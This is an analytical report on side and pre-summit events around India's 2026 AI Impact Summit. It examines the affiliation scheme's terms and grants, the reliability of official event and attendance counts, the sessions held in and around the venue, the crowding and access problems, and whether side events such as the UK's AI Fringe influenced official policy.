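Ministers and senior officials mostly appeared at events run by governments, international organisations or companies. Macron and Chappaz went to Station F. At the OECD, the South Korean and French data protection authorities held round tables for the heads of such agencies. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, ran an afternoon on information manipulation with the OECD. CPRG, a think tank, also attracted a senior official, Singh, though he came from its own country.

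Published programmes are an incomplete guide to attendance because they list speakers but not the audience. An official could have attended the civil society morning without anyone recording it, though this is less likely because the event ran from 9am to noon, while the leaders were meeting at the Grand Palais.

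## How did India's pre-summit programme work?

India's affiliation scheme was open to organisations anywhere in the world and ran for almost six months, whereas France had held most of its side events on a single day. By the government's count, the scheme attracted more than 1,300 proposals, and more than 500 events took place. Most were in India. No complete list seems to be public, so it is hard to tell who ran them.

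### The terms of the call

Government agencies, universities, international organisations, companies, non-profits, think tanks and industry associations could apply. In its call for proposals, IndiaAI suggested formats such as academic seminars, hackathons and fireside chats, and encouraged joint proposals from several countries or sectors.

Events had to take place between 11 August 2025 and 31 January 2026, and could be in person or hybrid but not fully virtual. The call gave no reason for excluding virtual events. In-person events let guests talk between sessions. They also produce better photographs, and hosts had to send photographs to IndiaAI afterwards. The rule was hardest on small groups that had no venue but could have run a webinar for almost nothing.

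#### Selection

Each event had to relate to the summit's seven themes, which included science, skills, safety, inclusion and economic growth. These were broad enough that few events about AI would have been rejected for their subject alone. IndiaAI also wanted a mix of participants, an original idea and some chance of influencing debate, particularly in the Global South. It promised to try to prioritise proposals from a wide range of countries. Like the French committee, it published no scoring method.

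IndiaAI assessed the host's past record and its ability to organise an international event, a criterion absent from the French charter. This protects a ministry from lending its logo to a conference that fails, and it helps reviewers sort many proposals quickly. It also favours established think tanks, universities and companies over the "underrepresented voices" that the call promised to amplify. A newcomer could apply with a better-known partner, though the partner would probably want a say in the programme.

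IndiaAI reviewed proposals as they came in and could deal with the earliest events first. It did not guarantee an answer before the event, so a host might have to print its programme without knowing whether it could use the logo. If the 1,300 proposals arrived over the 174-day event window, reviewers received an average of seven or eight a day. It is not clear how many people reviewed them or how many proposals they rejected.

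#### Costs and grants

IndiaAI reserved grants for exceptional cases and capped them at 200,000 rupees (about $2,200) for an event in India and 500,000 rupees (about $5,600) for one abroad. Hosts paid all other costs. The larger sum would have paid for a modest workshop.

IndiaAI reimbursed hosts for what they spent, up to the amount it had approved, but only after the event, once they had filed a report and invoices. If it had approved 200,000 rupees for a workshop that cost 350,000, the host would have had to cover the other 150,000. Hosts also needed enough cash to pay all the bills first, which is difficult for the groups most likely to ask for help. The number of grants is unknown.

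#### What hosts owed in return

Hosts had to submit a report within seven days, using a format that IndiaAI supplied. They also provided photographs and promotional material, which the government could publish free of charge on its websites and social media. IndiaAI could withdraw affiliation at any time if a host broke the terms.

The call required hosts only to "strive" to make events accessible, the same verb the French charter used. It did not require them to admit the public, and it did not forbid them to charge for tickets.

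Hosting appealed to companies partly because it offered access to officials. Heidlage and Gupta, in *India AI Impact Summit*, told clients of the consultancy BowerGroupAsia that hosting would strengthen "rapport with the government" and let businesses shape the summit's deliberations. The note also offered the firm's help in dealing with the IT ministry, so the firm had a reason to make hosting sound worthwhile.

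### What do the numbers count?

All the published totals come from the government, although news outlets carried them. The earliest is in AI Spectrum India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to Focus on Democratizing AI*, an undated report of a briefing by S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's most senior civil servant. The ministry gave a higher figure at a later press conference. NE Herald published the highest, from a government statement issued shortly before the summit.

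| When | Events | Outside India | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, with the regional conferences still in progress | About 300 | 57, in more than 25 countries | AI Spectrum India |
| Late January or early February 2026 | More than 480 | 83, in 30 countries | IT ministry press conference |
| Shortly before the summit | More than 500 | Not given | NE Herald |

These are running totals of the same series, so they differ mostly because they were taken on different dates. At the later press conference, the ministry said more activities would follow until 10 February, ten days after the end of the official window in the call.

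The figure of 1,300 is the number of proposals received. The 500 events equal about 38% of that number, but this is not a reliable acceptance rate for IndiaAI. Some hosts may have cancelled after winning approval, and others may have withdrawn or applied twice. Some of the 500 events may also have been the government's own, and it is unclear whether ministries had to submit proposals for those.

It is also unclear what counted as one event. STPI, a government body that supports software exporters and start-ups, has three entries for Bengaluru on its own list of pre-summit events. All three were at the same exhibition centre, and the descriptions refer to individual sessions, such as one in which eight start-ups met investors, so they could equally be parts of a single conference. If other hosts counted the same way, there could have been considerably fewer than 500 separate gatherings.

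The number 500 causes confusion because it refers to five different things. The statement in NE Herald uses it for pre-summit events, AI start-ups in an exhibition, sessions alongside the summit's main programme and prominent guests. The ministry also said it had consulted more than 500 organisations.

#### The 300,000 participants

According to the same statement, "seven flagship events" had more than 300,000 participants. This figure is not the total for the 500 pre-summit events, so it cannot be used to calculate their average attendance.

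The flagship programme consisted largely of the government's own competitions and exhibitions. According to AI Spectrum India, it included a contest for school pupils, a pitching event for start-ups, a research symposium and an AI exhibition at the summit venue. Three global challenges had together attracted over 15,000 registrations from 135 countries and around 4,700 submissions. Those registrations were about 5% of the 300,000, although more may have come in later. The government did not break down the rest. Since the exhibition had not yet opened, the total may have included expected visitors.

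No total attendance figure for the pre-summit events appears to exist.

### What did the government run itself?

#### The regional conferences

Seven regional conferences took place in Meghalaya, Gujarat, Odisha, Madhya Pradesh, Uttar Pradesh, Rajasthan and Kerala. IndiaAI organised them with state governments, central ministries and leading public institutes. This made them government events from the start, unlike a typical affiliated event, which an outside host proposed and paid for. The ministry reported them separately from the 480.

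The government had planned eight regional conferences. NeGD, the IT ministry's digital government division, listed one in Telangana, but later accounts omit it without explanation. The conferences were due to begin in October 2025, but the first opened on 3 December in Shillong, the capital of Meghalaya. More than 700 delegates attended, according to LatestLY's *IndiaAI, MeitY, Meghalaya Government Host First Regional AI Conference in Shillong* (2025). The conference's theme was smarter government and better lives.

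State leaders used the conferences to announce policies. *Government organises seven regional AI conferences to power India's AI vision* (2026) lists a new AI policy and web portal in Rajasthan, a state-funded AI programme in Uttar Pradesh and a space technology policy in Madhya Pradesh. Rajasthan also signed an agreement with Google, two academic institutions and a skills organisation. The states had presumably prepared these policies well in advance, so the launches are weak evidence of what was discussed at the conferences.

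The official terms were inconsistent. Asianet Newsable's *IndiaAI Mission to Host Regional Pre-Summit in Gandhinagar, Gujarat* called the Gujarat conference both a "Regional Conference" and a "Regional Pre-Summit Event". A reader who saw only the second name could easily mistake the conference for one of the affiliated events.

#### Pre-summit events by public bodies

Government agencies could apply under the call, and some ran many events. STPI's lists include at least 12 entries in nine cities. Several events were in places that rarely host technology conferences, such as Deoghar and Guwahati in eastern India. STPI called its meeting in Kakinada, on the south-east coast, the first major AI summit in that region. Others took place in hotels such as the Taj Mahal in Lucknow and the Hyatt in Dehradun. The lists give speakers and themes but not costs.

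The IT ministry held pre-summit sessions of its own in October 2025 on subjects such as trustworthy AI in telecoms and the future workforce. KNN India named 14 organisations that took part. Eleven were companies, including Reliance Jio, Airtel, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The other three were UNESCO, a university and a state telecoms laboratory.

#### Consultations

According to AI Spectrum India, more than 600 citizens also gave their opinions through MyGov, the government's online platform for public comment, and officials held brainstorming sessions in Oslo, Tokyo, New York and Paris. The ministry said that all this had shaped the themes of the summit's seven working groups. Six hundred responses was very few for a country of more than 1.4 billion people, and the French consultation had received more than 11,000.

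### Examples from five kinds of host

#### Companies

IBM billed its existing conference on corporate social responsibility, the IBM India CSR Annual Summit 2025, as "A Pre-Summit Event - AI Impact Summit 2026". It held the conference at the Le Méridien hotel in central New Delhi and promised to bring together policymakers, business leaders, educators and innovators. Entry was by invitation, but people could submit an expression of interest. IBM probably paid for the event, since the registration page lists no sponsor. The page also gives no attendance figure.

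Besides Intel, AI4India's partners in the January event at IIT Delhi were IHFC, a robotics hub based at the institute, and BharatGen, a publicly funded project to build AI models for Indian languages. Start-ups and research teams had until 24 December to apply. The Tribune reported that IHFC might invest up to 20 million rupees in projects within its remit. That is 100 times the largest grant IndiaAI would give for an event in India, so entrepreneurs had good reason to attend, regardless of what the event contributed to the summit.

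LatestLY's *Inclusive AI for India in Focus at AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) advertised more than 30 speakers from government, universities and business. Lokmat Times' *AI Impact Pre-Summit 2026 reinforced India's emerging leadership in shaping AI* (2026) then reported "a consensus on the need for India-specific, inclusive, and people-centric artificial intelligence", a goal that few people at such an event would be likely to oppose. The coverage does not include details of how the partners shared the costs.

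#### Think tanks

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a large Indian think tank, was one of the busiest hosts. *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Yadav, Heyes and Sarma, 2026) lists 22 pre-summit events that ORF held with partners between August 2025 and January 2026, eight in India and 14 abroad. India's foreign ministry was a partner in two of the Delhi events, and Indian diplomatic missions were partners in Geneva and Paris. The Reliance Foundation, the charitable arm of one of India's largest companies, was a partner in two events on the same day in New York. Partners may have given money, but the list does not show who paid for what.

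Some of the most senior guests attended a closed meeting in New Delhi that ORF ran with Carnegie India and an Oxford University research group. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) called it an official pre-summit event and named some of the guests, including the Indian government's principal scientific adviser, the head of IndiaAI, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and executives from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. None of the people named came from a trade union or a campaign group. One panel discussed caste bias, which international debates often overlook.

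The Oxford researchers also met ministry officials and a senior telecoms executive during the trip, and had informal dinners with parliamentarians. The same meeting is missing from ORF's list of 22, which suggests that even a host's list can be incomplete.

Carnegie India ran a larger event with the foreign ministry at the Oberoi hotel in New Delhi on 10 and 11 December. According to Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report* (2025), over 200 people took part in the closed sessions and more than 1,200 attended the public ones. The second figure includes people watching online, so it is hard to compare with the attendance at Shillong.

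#### A university

On the same two days, the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras held a pre-summit event in Chennai, about 1,700 km away. It opened with a ceremony on the evening of 10 December, followed by a full day of sessions. A closed working group meeting for the summit took place alongside the sessions, according to Digital India's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave*. The meeting was hybrid, so a member who had gone to Delhi for the Carnegie event could still join.

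IndiaAI both approved and co-hosted the Chennai event, which makes it very hard to distinguish an affiliated event from a government one. Neither Digital India's announcement nor the news agency report in LatestLY's *IIT Madras, IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave on Safe, Trusted AI* (2025) gives the budget. IIT Madras is a public university and IndiaAI is a state programme, so public money very likely covered at least part of the cost.

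#### Civil society

The Global Network Initiative worked with the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi. The Initiative's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities* lists seven events before the summit week, four of which the Indian government accredited. The first of the seven, in Oslo on 25 June 2025, could not have qualified for accreditation because it took place before the official window opened.

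The Global Network Initiative named three of the accredited events in an earlier account. Two were sessions at other organisations' meetings, one at a workshop on freedom of expression at a university in Buenos Aires and the other at a conference on digital public infrastructure in Cape Town. The third was a full day in New Delhi on AI safety and the Global South. Holding a session at an existing conference saves a lot of money and provides an audience, although most of those people have come for something else.

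Global Network Initiative's *Shaping the Road to the AI Impact Summit in India* describes an officially recognised workshop with speakers from governments, the United Nations and civil society in the Global South. It found the state of AI governance "defined by both optimism and opacity", so a host could evidently be critical, at least in general terms, without losing official recognition. The two organisations later thanked Google, Amazon, Mozilla and several foundations for sponsoring a meeting during the summit week, but that list does not show who paid for the autumn events.

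CPRG, the Indian think tank that had held panels in Paris, ran a seminar on inclusion. One speaker argued that AI tools should grow out of the needs of different communities, just as audiobooks began as an aid for some people and ended up helping everyone. Another discussed how AI could serve tribal communities without harming indigenous knowledge. LatestLY's report was titled *CPRG Hosts Dialogue Ahead of the India AI Impact Summit 2026*, but anyone could hold a dialogue "ahead of" the summit, so the title is not evidence that IndiaAI had approved the seminar.

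#### Abroad

On 3 November 2025 ORF held a round table in Cairo with the Egyptian Centre for Economic Studies on what the region expected from the summit. Yadav and colleagues report that participants proposed an international fund for AI infrastructure, another for multilingual AI, and an alliance of Middle Eastern and North African countries to pool energy, talent and data. Ten days later, participants at a round table in Johannesburg suggested an "AI Transparency Forum" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks in the world's financial system.

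These were among the more specific proposals from any of the events, detailed enough that an official could have looked at what each would cost. ORF describes its events as "widely attended" by prominent people but gives no attendance figures for Cairo or Johannesburg. It is also unclear which of the two partners paid in either city.

### Which sectors and regions dominated?

By the time of the ministry's later press conference, about 83% of the events had taken place in India. The other 83 events were spread over 30 countries, fewer than three per country on average. The share held abroad had fallen slightly since the earlier briefing, from 19% to 17%, even though IndiaAI had promised to favour a wide spread of countries. IndiaAI may have kept that promise and still received most of its proposals from Indian hosts, who would have found it easier to hear about the scheme and invite officials.

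The distribution among foreign countries is much less certain. Heidlage and Gupta gave five examples of foreign cities with co-branded events: San Francisco, New York, Seattle, Barcelona and Geneva. All are in the United States or Europe, where their clients were perhaps most likely to be interested. By contrast, seven of ORF's own 14 foreign events were in Africa or the Gulf, and the other seven were in Europe or the United States. Neither set is a fair sample, since each reflects one organisation's contacts.

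Nobody has published a breakdown of the hosts by sector. The lists from ORF, STPI and the Global Network Initiative contain 38 events, counting only the Initiative's four accredited ones. That is less than 8% of the total, even if IndiaAI approved every event on ORF's list. These three organisations were also unusually active, so their lists would not include a company or college that held a single event, as most hosts may have done.

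The closest available count covers the summit week itself. Apar Gupta, founder director of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, analysed 793 public events. He found that government bodies helped organise about 40% of them, and multinational companies and industry associations were responsible for another 35%, according to The Federal's *Will AI summit deliver outcomes benefiting Global South* (2026). In *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, Sinha (2026) used the same analysis to argue that industry had driven the agenda and civil society had played a smaller part.

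The pre-summit events may have been similar. Public bodies and companies appear in most of the examples above, and they could more easily pay for a hotel and show a record of organising conferences. But a host in Guwahati or Buenos Aires did not need to travel to Delhi, which should have made the pre-summit scheme easier for small organisations to join, so the proportions could be quite different.

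IndiaAI should be able to settle this, because every applicant had to give it the event's venue, date and subject, and every affiliated host had to send it a report. Its public page on the scheme explains how to apply but does not name the events IndiaAI approved. A list of those events with each host's name, type and country would allow a proper count, and listing the government's own events separately would show how much of the programme came from outside the state.

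## What happened inside and outside the venue in New Delhi?

India gave outside organisations rooms in the summit's convention centre, Bharat Mandapam, and about 500 sessions took place there. People could register for the summit without an invitation, but leaders and company chiefs held their main meetings in private. Elsewhere in the city, researchers, AI safety groups and Indian campaigners ran their own events. Crowds and road closures made many of these hard to reach.

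### The second call for proposals

IndiaAI took proposals for main-summit sessions from 15 October to 15 November 2025, while the pre-summit programme was under way. The same kinds of organisation could apply, and IndiaAI again ruled out fully virtual events. This time it had a limited number of rooms, from meeting rooms for 100 people to an auditorium for 3,000, so it accepted only one proposal per applicant and allotted the slots competitively.

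Applicants had to send an agenda and a provisional list of speakers and substitutes. IndiaAI also considered applicants' record as organisers, as it had for the pre-summit events. The numbers of applications and refusals are unknown.

Selected hosts had to update IndiaAI every week on their speakers, publicity and preparations, and could lose their slot if they did not. If IndiaAI cancelled a session, it would not pay for the host's flights or other losses. Hosts also had to submit a report afterwards, as pre-summit hosts did. IndiaAI told them to look for the report's deadline among the call's key dates, but it listed only application dates there.

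Hosts also had to keep their sessions "consistent with the objectives of the Summit" and free of "inappropriate material". IndiaAI could have used either condition to remove a panel on police use of facial recognition, for example. No panel is known to have been removed on these grounds, and at least one session was about restricting AI. On 18 February the Ada Lovelace Institute discussed how governments might jointly enforce "red lines", meaning risks and harms that no country should accept.

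### Was a session inside the venue still a side event?

Organisers used different names for these sessions. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies advertised three "side events", all at Bharat Mandapam. J-PAL, a research network that tests anti-poverty programmes, called its own session an "official Summit event". Official descriptions also differed. IndiaAI's call described the sessions as part of the summit programme, while an announcement carried by AI Spectrum India placed them "alongside the main programme".

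An event could also be official without being held at Bharat Mandapam. On 17 February, the Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance held a meeting on AI governance at the India International Centre. CADE's *Multistakeholder AI governance event held in New Delhi* (2026) called it an "official satellite meeting".

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, held events both inside and outside the venue. Its *Reflections on the 2026 India AI Impact Summit* describes a packed room at Bharat Mandapam for a demonstration of BioVault, which lets researchers analyse genetic data without copying it to a central store. The next morning, a smaller group discussed the policy questions at the India International Centre. OpenMined listed both events under the summit's science theme.

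The venue still made a practical difference to hosts. Those at Bharat Mandapam depended on IndiaAI for the timetable and on security staff to let people in, while those at the India International Centre had to arrange a room but could carry on when the main venue was shut.

This overlap also makes the sessions hard to count. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, put the number at over 500. Gupta (2026), in *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, cited the Internet Freedom Foundation's count of 793 public events. The higher figure may include events elsewhere in the city, since Sinha said the foundation's analysis covered side events as well as the official programme. The difference between the two counts would then be roughly 300 side events, which matches the number in Ganesh (2026), *Dreams and Realities in Modi’s AI Impact Summit*. None of the sources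 explained its count, so the match could be a coincidence.

### Three contrasting hosts

The UN office had the most prominent speakers of the three. It listed ten for its 55-minute session on science and AI governance on 20 February, including Secretary-General António Guterres, Microsoft's president Brad Smith, Yoshua Bengio, the French envoy Anne Bouverot and Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo. That allowed an average of five and a half minutes per speaker, with no time for audience questions.

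In that afternoon's session, on children's safety, Chris Lehane of OpenAI was on the same panel as Megan Garcia, who campaigns against harm from chatbots. The UN office's third event, on economic development after 2030, was inside the venue but closed to the public. Its 14 listed speakers included people from the World Bank, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The UN office did not publish the cost of the three events or the size of their audiences.

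The University of Sheffield, Connected by Data and the Ada Lovelace Institute organised a session on public attitudes to AI. Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data (2026), a network that promotes better use of data, listed it for 11am to noon on Monday 16 February at the British Council's exhibition stand. Exhibitors had to leave the hall at around midday that day because Prime Minister Narendra Modi was coming. It is unclear whether the session finished on time, how many people heard it or who paid for it.

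The Indian company Sarvam AI launched a product at the summit. *At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi* (2026), an enthusiastic account by a visitor from the University of Cambridge, reports that Sarvam's keynote drew a bigger audience than the whole Paris summit. The largest auditorium IndiaAI had offered held 3,000 people, so the claim could be true if it counts only the 1,500 or so guests at the Grand Palais, but it is unlikely to be true if it includes the 4,000 at the Paris Business Day.

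Companies could also run sessions with non-commercial partners. The software company SAS ran one with the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, on how poorer countries could change the AI economy.

### What stayed closed

Hosts whose proposals were accepted got a room, but no right to attend the meetings of leaders or ministers. On Thursday 19 February the organisers closed the summit to general visitors for restricted sessions, according to Outlook Business' *India AI Impact Summit Extended Till February 21; Here's Why* (2026). The Global Partnership listed no sessions by its members that day.

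Gupta noted that company chiefs had a "CEO Roundtable" and governments had the leaders' plenary, but trade unionists and human rights defenders had nothing of similar standing. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, welcomed the first summit that was not invitation-only, but pointed out that civil society was shut out of the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the big technology companies were there, according to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026). Nelson was speaking on a women-only panel, held in a distant room in the last slot of the last day.

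Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026) describes many of the top sessions as "reserved for the few". But it also reports varied debates in the open sessions and side events, and participants who seemed less in awe of big technology companies than at earlier summits.

### Events elsewhere in Delhi

The events below were all outside Bharat Mandapam. They are the ones with the fullest records and may not be typical.

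| Event | Organisers | Funders | Access | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participatory AI symposium (PAIRS) | Connected by Data, Aapti Institute | AI Collaborative, small donations | In person and online | Unknown |
| Convening on AI governance | Global Network Initiative, Centre for Communication Governance | Technology companies and foundations | Unclear | Unknown |
| AI Safety Connect Day | AI Safety Connect, International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | Three philanthropic funders and an investment firm | Invitation only | About 250 |
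| "Red Lines to Baselines" round table | IT for Change and partners | Unknown | Unclear | More than 40 organisations and specialists |
| Dialogue on control over data | IT for Change, Australian government, two other groups | Unknown | Closed | Unknown |
| "Shaping Tomorrow" reception | British High Commissioner | Unknown | Unclear | Over 1,000 |

#### PAIRS 2026

The Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium, or PAIRS, is a meeting about how the public can take part in decisions on AI. Its first edition was an independent side event of the Paris summit. The 2026 edition began online on 17 February. PAIRS invited delegates already in Delhi to watch together at the Taj Mahal hotel, where Jindal Global Law School hosted them. The in-person symposium followed on 18 February at the India International Centre.

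CoRE Stack, a project that took part, counted over 90 presentations. One topic was the habit of describing data labelling and content moderation as "participation" while exploiting the people who do the work. Ganesh, a Cambridge researcher who attended, wished PAIRS did not have to be a "fringe event", because she thought many people at the main summit would have been interested. She also saw value in ignoring the "hype and hoopla".

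Connected by Data's *AI Collaborative* is named after the funder, whose grant covered the events in India and further meetings through the year. The size of the grant is not public. PAIRS also asked the public for donations to help presenters travel to Delhi. Its fundraising account shows total income of £2,562.51.

#### AI governance and safety meetings

The Global Network Initiative and its partner could offer more help with travel. According to the Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* (2026), they brought close to 50 academics and civil society leaders to Delhi from the "Global Majority", a term for Africa, Asia, Latin America and their diasporas. They held two full-day events. Officials from India, Brazil, Denmark, France and Germany attended the meeting on 17 February. The organisers' figure of more than 400 participants covers their whole project on AI governance, so it may include people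 who came to earlier events.

AI Safety Connect, which had also met in Paris, held its main day on 18 February at the Imperial hotel. It began with high-level discussions in the morning and split into technical and policy sessions in the afternoon. One workshop covered how governments should define and control unacceptable risks from AI, much the same subject as the Ada Lovelace Institute's session at Bharat Mandapam that morning.

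The day's supporters were the Minderoo Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, the grant-making fund AISTOF and the investment firm Sympatico Ventures. The organisers did not state the amounts. Lokmat Times' *AI Safety Connect convenes 250 global leaders in New Delhi* (2026) reports that around 250 people attended. The organisers had announced the same number before the event, so it may be a target rather than a count.

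AI Safety Connect held a second event at the same hotel, an evening mainly for industry. Asianet Newsable's *Industry leaders discuss AI safety responsibility in New Delhi event* (2026) names the DGA Group, a consultancy, as co-host. Representatives of technology companies, financial institutions and government attended.

PAIRS, AI Safety Connect Day and IT for Change's round table all took place on 18 February. Anyone interested in both safety and public participation had to choose among the events or spend part of the day travelling between them.

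#### Critics and protesters

No counter-summit like the one in Paris is known to have taken place in New Delhi. Indian critics mostly published reports or held their own meetings, and some also took part in the official process. IT for Change, an Indian group that works on technology and social justice, joined three consultations by the summit's working groups. Its director, Anita Gurumurthy, spoke in the Ada Lovelace Institute's session. On the same day, IT for Change held a round table on the minimum political, economic and ecological conditions for acceptable AI. The group also held a closed 90-minute dialogue with the Australian government.

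The Internet Freedom Foundation was more openly hostile. Five days before the summit, it released a report with the Center for the Study of Organized Hate on the use of AI for hate speech, surveillance and repression against Indian minorities. The center's announcement, *AI-Enabled Hate and Repression as India Hosts AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), contrasts these practices with the government's language about AI. Gupta, the foundation's director, linked the small role of Indian civil society at the summit to shrinking freedom for human rights groups. That loss of freedom might also help explain why nobody organised a larger counter-event.

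International groups criticised the summit after it ended. Amnesty International's *Global/India* (2026) says strong engagement with civil society and affected communities was "woefully absent from the start". It asks governments for binding rules and real ways for the public to participate. AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact Beyond Impact Lingo* (2026) finds "a preference for spectacle over meaningful impact" and asks whether campaigners should reclaim or reject words such as "sovereignty" and "democratization". Before that report, AI Now and the Aapti Institute had made a bingo card of the summit's jargon.

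The best-known protest was about a trade deal with the United States and had little to do with AI policy. Members of the Youth Congress, the youth wing of India's main opposition party, took off their shirts in the exhibition hall to oppose the deal.

### How many people came?

Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Witnessed Extensive Participation of Public* (2026) gives the official final figure as about 600,000 people in person, far more than the reported number of registrations. The Independent's *India’s flagship AI summit descends into chaos amid long queues* gives over 250,000 registrations on the opening day, and Outlook Business later reported over 300,000. Unless hundreds of thousands got in without registering, the final figure probably counts visits, so a person who came on three days would be counted three times.

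Mukesh (2026), in *Over 2.5 Lakh At AI Summit In Delhi On Day 2*, quoted the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, as saying that over 250,000 people, most under 30, had attended the exhibition. By Friday evening his figure had risen to more than 500,000, according to News On AIR's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw terms AI Impact Summit a grand success* (2026). Ganesh, by contrast, cited reports of 70,000 people on the first day and 250,000 over all five. The minister's first total matches both the number of registrations and the number of people the government had expected at the exhibition, so he may have given registrations as attendance.

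The government added a day on 21 February and kept the exhibition open until 8pm to ease the crowding. Thursday was closed to general visitors, so 600,000 visits would average 120,000 on each of the five open days.

These totals are not a reliable guide to how many people attended the sessions, because many may have come only for the exhibition. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". It drew people who were unlikely to have had a place at Bletchley. Ganesh saw young people recording whole panels on their phones and asking questions. She also met entrepreneurs who walked off once they realised she had no money, computing power or data to offer. Tata Consultancy Services, a large Indian IT company, brought 1,553 rural women to learn about AI.

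### Queues, closures and traffic

Monday was the worst day. Business Today's *Day 1 of AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that security checks emptied the halls and shut the gates for several hours. Nolan's *Inside India’s AI Impact Summit* (2026) says the gates stayed closed to new and returning visitors until around 6pm. The founder of NeoSapien, a wearables company exhibiting there, found his display devices missing when his team got back in, but the police later recovered them.

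Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that unclear instructions left delegates scrambling to collect their belongings. Others watched important guests pass the long queues, according to The Wire's *Long Queues, Poor Planning and Allegations of Theft*. Vaishnaw apologised, and the organisers promised better crowd control. Voice&Data's *Vaishnaw apologises for Day 1 chaos at India AI Impact Summit* notes that people could watch many sessions live online.

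Problems continued after Monday. Police closed whole roads to let leaders and executives pass, stranding speakers across the city. One visitor told Nolan she had travelled for three hours and then queued for two. Security staff sometimes refused to let people bring in laptops, keys or earbuds. Some speakers learned the time and place of their session too late, and several panels went ahead with someone missing. Even Mukesh Ambani, Asia's richest man, struggled to get through security, according to Bloomberg's *Modi’s Chaotic AI Summit Showed India’s Clout and Constraints* (2026).

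The traffic affected outside events too. Bengio was due to discuss the International AI Safety Report at the Canadian embassy, but he spent 45 minutes at a roadblock and had to speak by video link.

Ganesh thought some of the criticism was unfair. She wrote that the congestion had surprised none of the Indian participants, and she objected to treating it as evidence that India could not deliver on its AI plans.

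### Hotels, visas and dates

Foreign visitors also faced high hotel prices. Bloomberg's *Hotels Hit $33,000 a Night in Delhi for India AI Summit* (2026) is about the most exclusive suites, which few participants would have booked. According to Asian Hospitality, a room at the Leela Palace cost about $3,600 on 16 February and $662 a month later. The national hotel association called such figures misleading, because guests had booked most rooms at negotiated rates, and said its member hotels charged an average of between $482 and $723 a night.

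At those average prices, all the money in the PAIRS account would have covered five to seven nights for one presenter, not including a flight. Presenters could have found cheaper guesthouses, but they would still have had to get across the city.

Visas were easier to arrange than hotels. In *Plan Your Travel*, IndiaAI promised free visas to all accredited delegates and their spouses, including those with ordinary passports. Citizens of eligible countries could apply online for a conference visa. IndiaAI said that Overseas Citizens of India, who are people of Indian origin with long-term residence rights, needed government permission in advance to attend as delegates. Since the free visa depended on accreditation to the summit, it is unclear whether it also covered people who came only for an independent event such as PAIRS.

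The dates kept some people away regardless of cost. Nelson pointed out that the summit coincided with Lunar New Year, China's most important family holiday, and with the start of Ramadan.

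## Did the side events feed into the official summits?

There is no good evidence that a fringe, side or pre-summit event changed the wording of any summit declaration. Britain collected outside opinions mainly through its own workshops. France asked event hosts for papers, but their events took place too late to affect the text. India asked for reports early enough to be useful, though it is unclear what officials did with them. The clearer results are indirect, such as coalitions and meetings that continued after the summits.

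### How the AI Fringe wrote its paper

The AI Fringe of 2023 had no formal channel to the Bletchley summit. Its main attempt to reach policymakers was *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, the paper it published afterwards. According to the AI Fringe, the editorial team came from Milltown Partners, Faculty, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Connected by Data and Responsible AI UK.

Academia, civil society and industry each had a chapter on regulation, skills and the adoption of AI. A fourth chapter covered the People's Panel. Organisations from each sector collected opinions from their peers and summarised what the sector broadly agreed on. The editors did not try to reconcile the sectors' views, because they wanted policymakers to see where they would have to choose between them.

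The chapters drew on the Fringe to different degrees. Responsible AI UK and the Alan Turing Institute used interviews, written contributions and separate round tables, as well as the week's talks, for the academic chapter. Six organisations contributed to the civil society chapter, including Promising Trouble, which had run its own forum at the Wellcome Collection. Faculty edited the industry chapter and did not name the companies that contributed to it, so policymakers could not tell how many companies had made a given demand.

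The contributors looked up their sources between 15 November 2023 and 17 January 2024, according to their footnotes, so work on the paper began within two weeks of the event. The paper came out on 26 February 2024, and Connected by Data announced it to the Panel's followers the next day.

These were the main requests:

| Subject | Academia | Civil society | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Laws for specific uses, such as policing, with an oversight body | An act of Parliament giving regulators access to information about AI systems and placing legal duties on developers and users | Rules that vary with the use and the risk, drawn up in close partnership with companies |
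| Skills | Training for people who use AI at work, through incentives or regulation | Training for marginalised groups, and a bill on AI in the workplace | Visas for skilled staff, and public education about AI |
| Adoption | Tools that value human ability and help to counter misinformation | Compulsory transparency, especially in public services, and funding for civil society | Affordable computing power and open datasets for training AI |

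Civil society and industry both wanted regulators to have more resources and authority, but they differed on how much new law Britain needed. Civil society groups said a data protection bill already before Parliament was the only chance to act soon. Industry contributors argued that if people understood AI better, the government could rely less on "one-size-fits-all" regulation.

Some of these requests were specific enough to trace. If the government had consulted on an "Employment, Workplace AI and Algorithmic Systems at Work Bill", the title the civil society groups proposed, the link to their work would have been obvious. A request to make AI development more inclusive is much harder to trace, because so many other people made the same request.

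### Did the white paper response reflect the Fringe?

In the foreword, the organisers found it "encouraging" that the government's response to its AI white paper consultation reflected some issues raised at the Fringe. They mentioned bias and discrimination, privacy and data protection, and skills and training. They did not claim to have caused this, and the dates give little support to such a claim:

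- March 2023: the government publishes its white paper, a statement of proposed policy
- June 2023: the consultation closes
- 30 October to 3 November 2023: the AI Fringe takes place
- 6 February 2024: the government publishes its response
- 26 February 2024: the AI Fringe publishes its paper

The paper came out 20 days after the response, so it is very unlikely to have influenced it. The talks could have, because they took place three months earlier and several officials heard some of them.

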